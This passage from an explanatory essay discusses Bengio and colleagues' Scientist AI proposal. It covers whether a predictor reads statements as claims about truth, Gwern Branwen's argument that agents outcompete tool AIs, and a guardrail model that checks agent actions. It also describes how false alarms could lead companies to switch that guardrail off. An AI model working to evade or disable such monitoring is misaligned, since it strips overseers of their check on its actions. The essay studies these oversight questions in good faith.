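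A similar problem can still arise over what the system's sentences mean. A predictor might treat "this program is correct" as meaning "a careful engineer would call it correct", and account for most of the data just as well. Bengio and colleagues, who include Ward, assume that the predictor will usually interpret such sentences as claims about what is true, because truth explains more. Astronomy offers some support, since an unseen planet explained the irregular orbit of Uranus in 1846 and no astronomer's opinion could have. The assumption is weaker on subjects where the data consist almost entirely of what people say, and Bengio and colleagues present it as something to test. They also concede that the system might have beliefs it can't put into words, so the problem isn't fully solved.

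### Whether agents would win anyway

Even if Scientist AI worked, people might prefer agents. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen compared *tool AIs*, which only give people information, with *agent AIs*, which act. Branwen argued that agents would be worth more because they don't have to wait for a person at each step. They should also become more intelligent, because they can choose what data to gather, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

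Bengio and colleagues have a good reply to the point about learning. Scientist AI could calculate which experiment would best distinguish between the competing theories, and people could then run it. But this wouldn't make people work any faster, and the researchers accept that commercial and military competition favours agents. They propose the guardrail partly for this reason, since it would let agents work at their own speed.

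Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with the richest AI companies. The guardrail would also have to avoid false alarms. If it blocked 1% of harmless actions, it would interrupt a harmless task as long as Mythos 5's run of nearly 1,900 actions about 19 times, and a company in a hurry might switch the guardrail off. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can remove that pressure to hurry, and they hope countries will agree more easily if they can get many of AI's benefits without agents.
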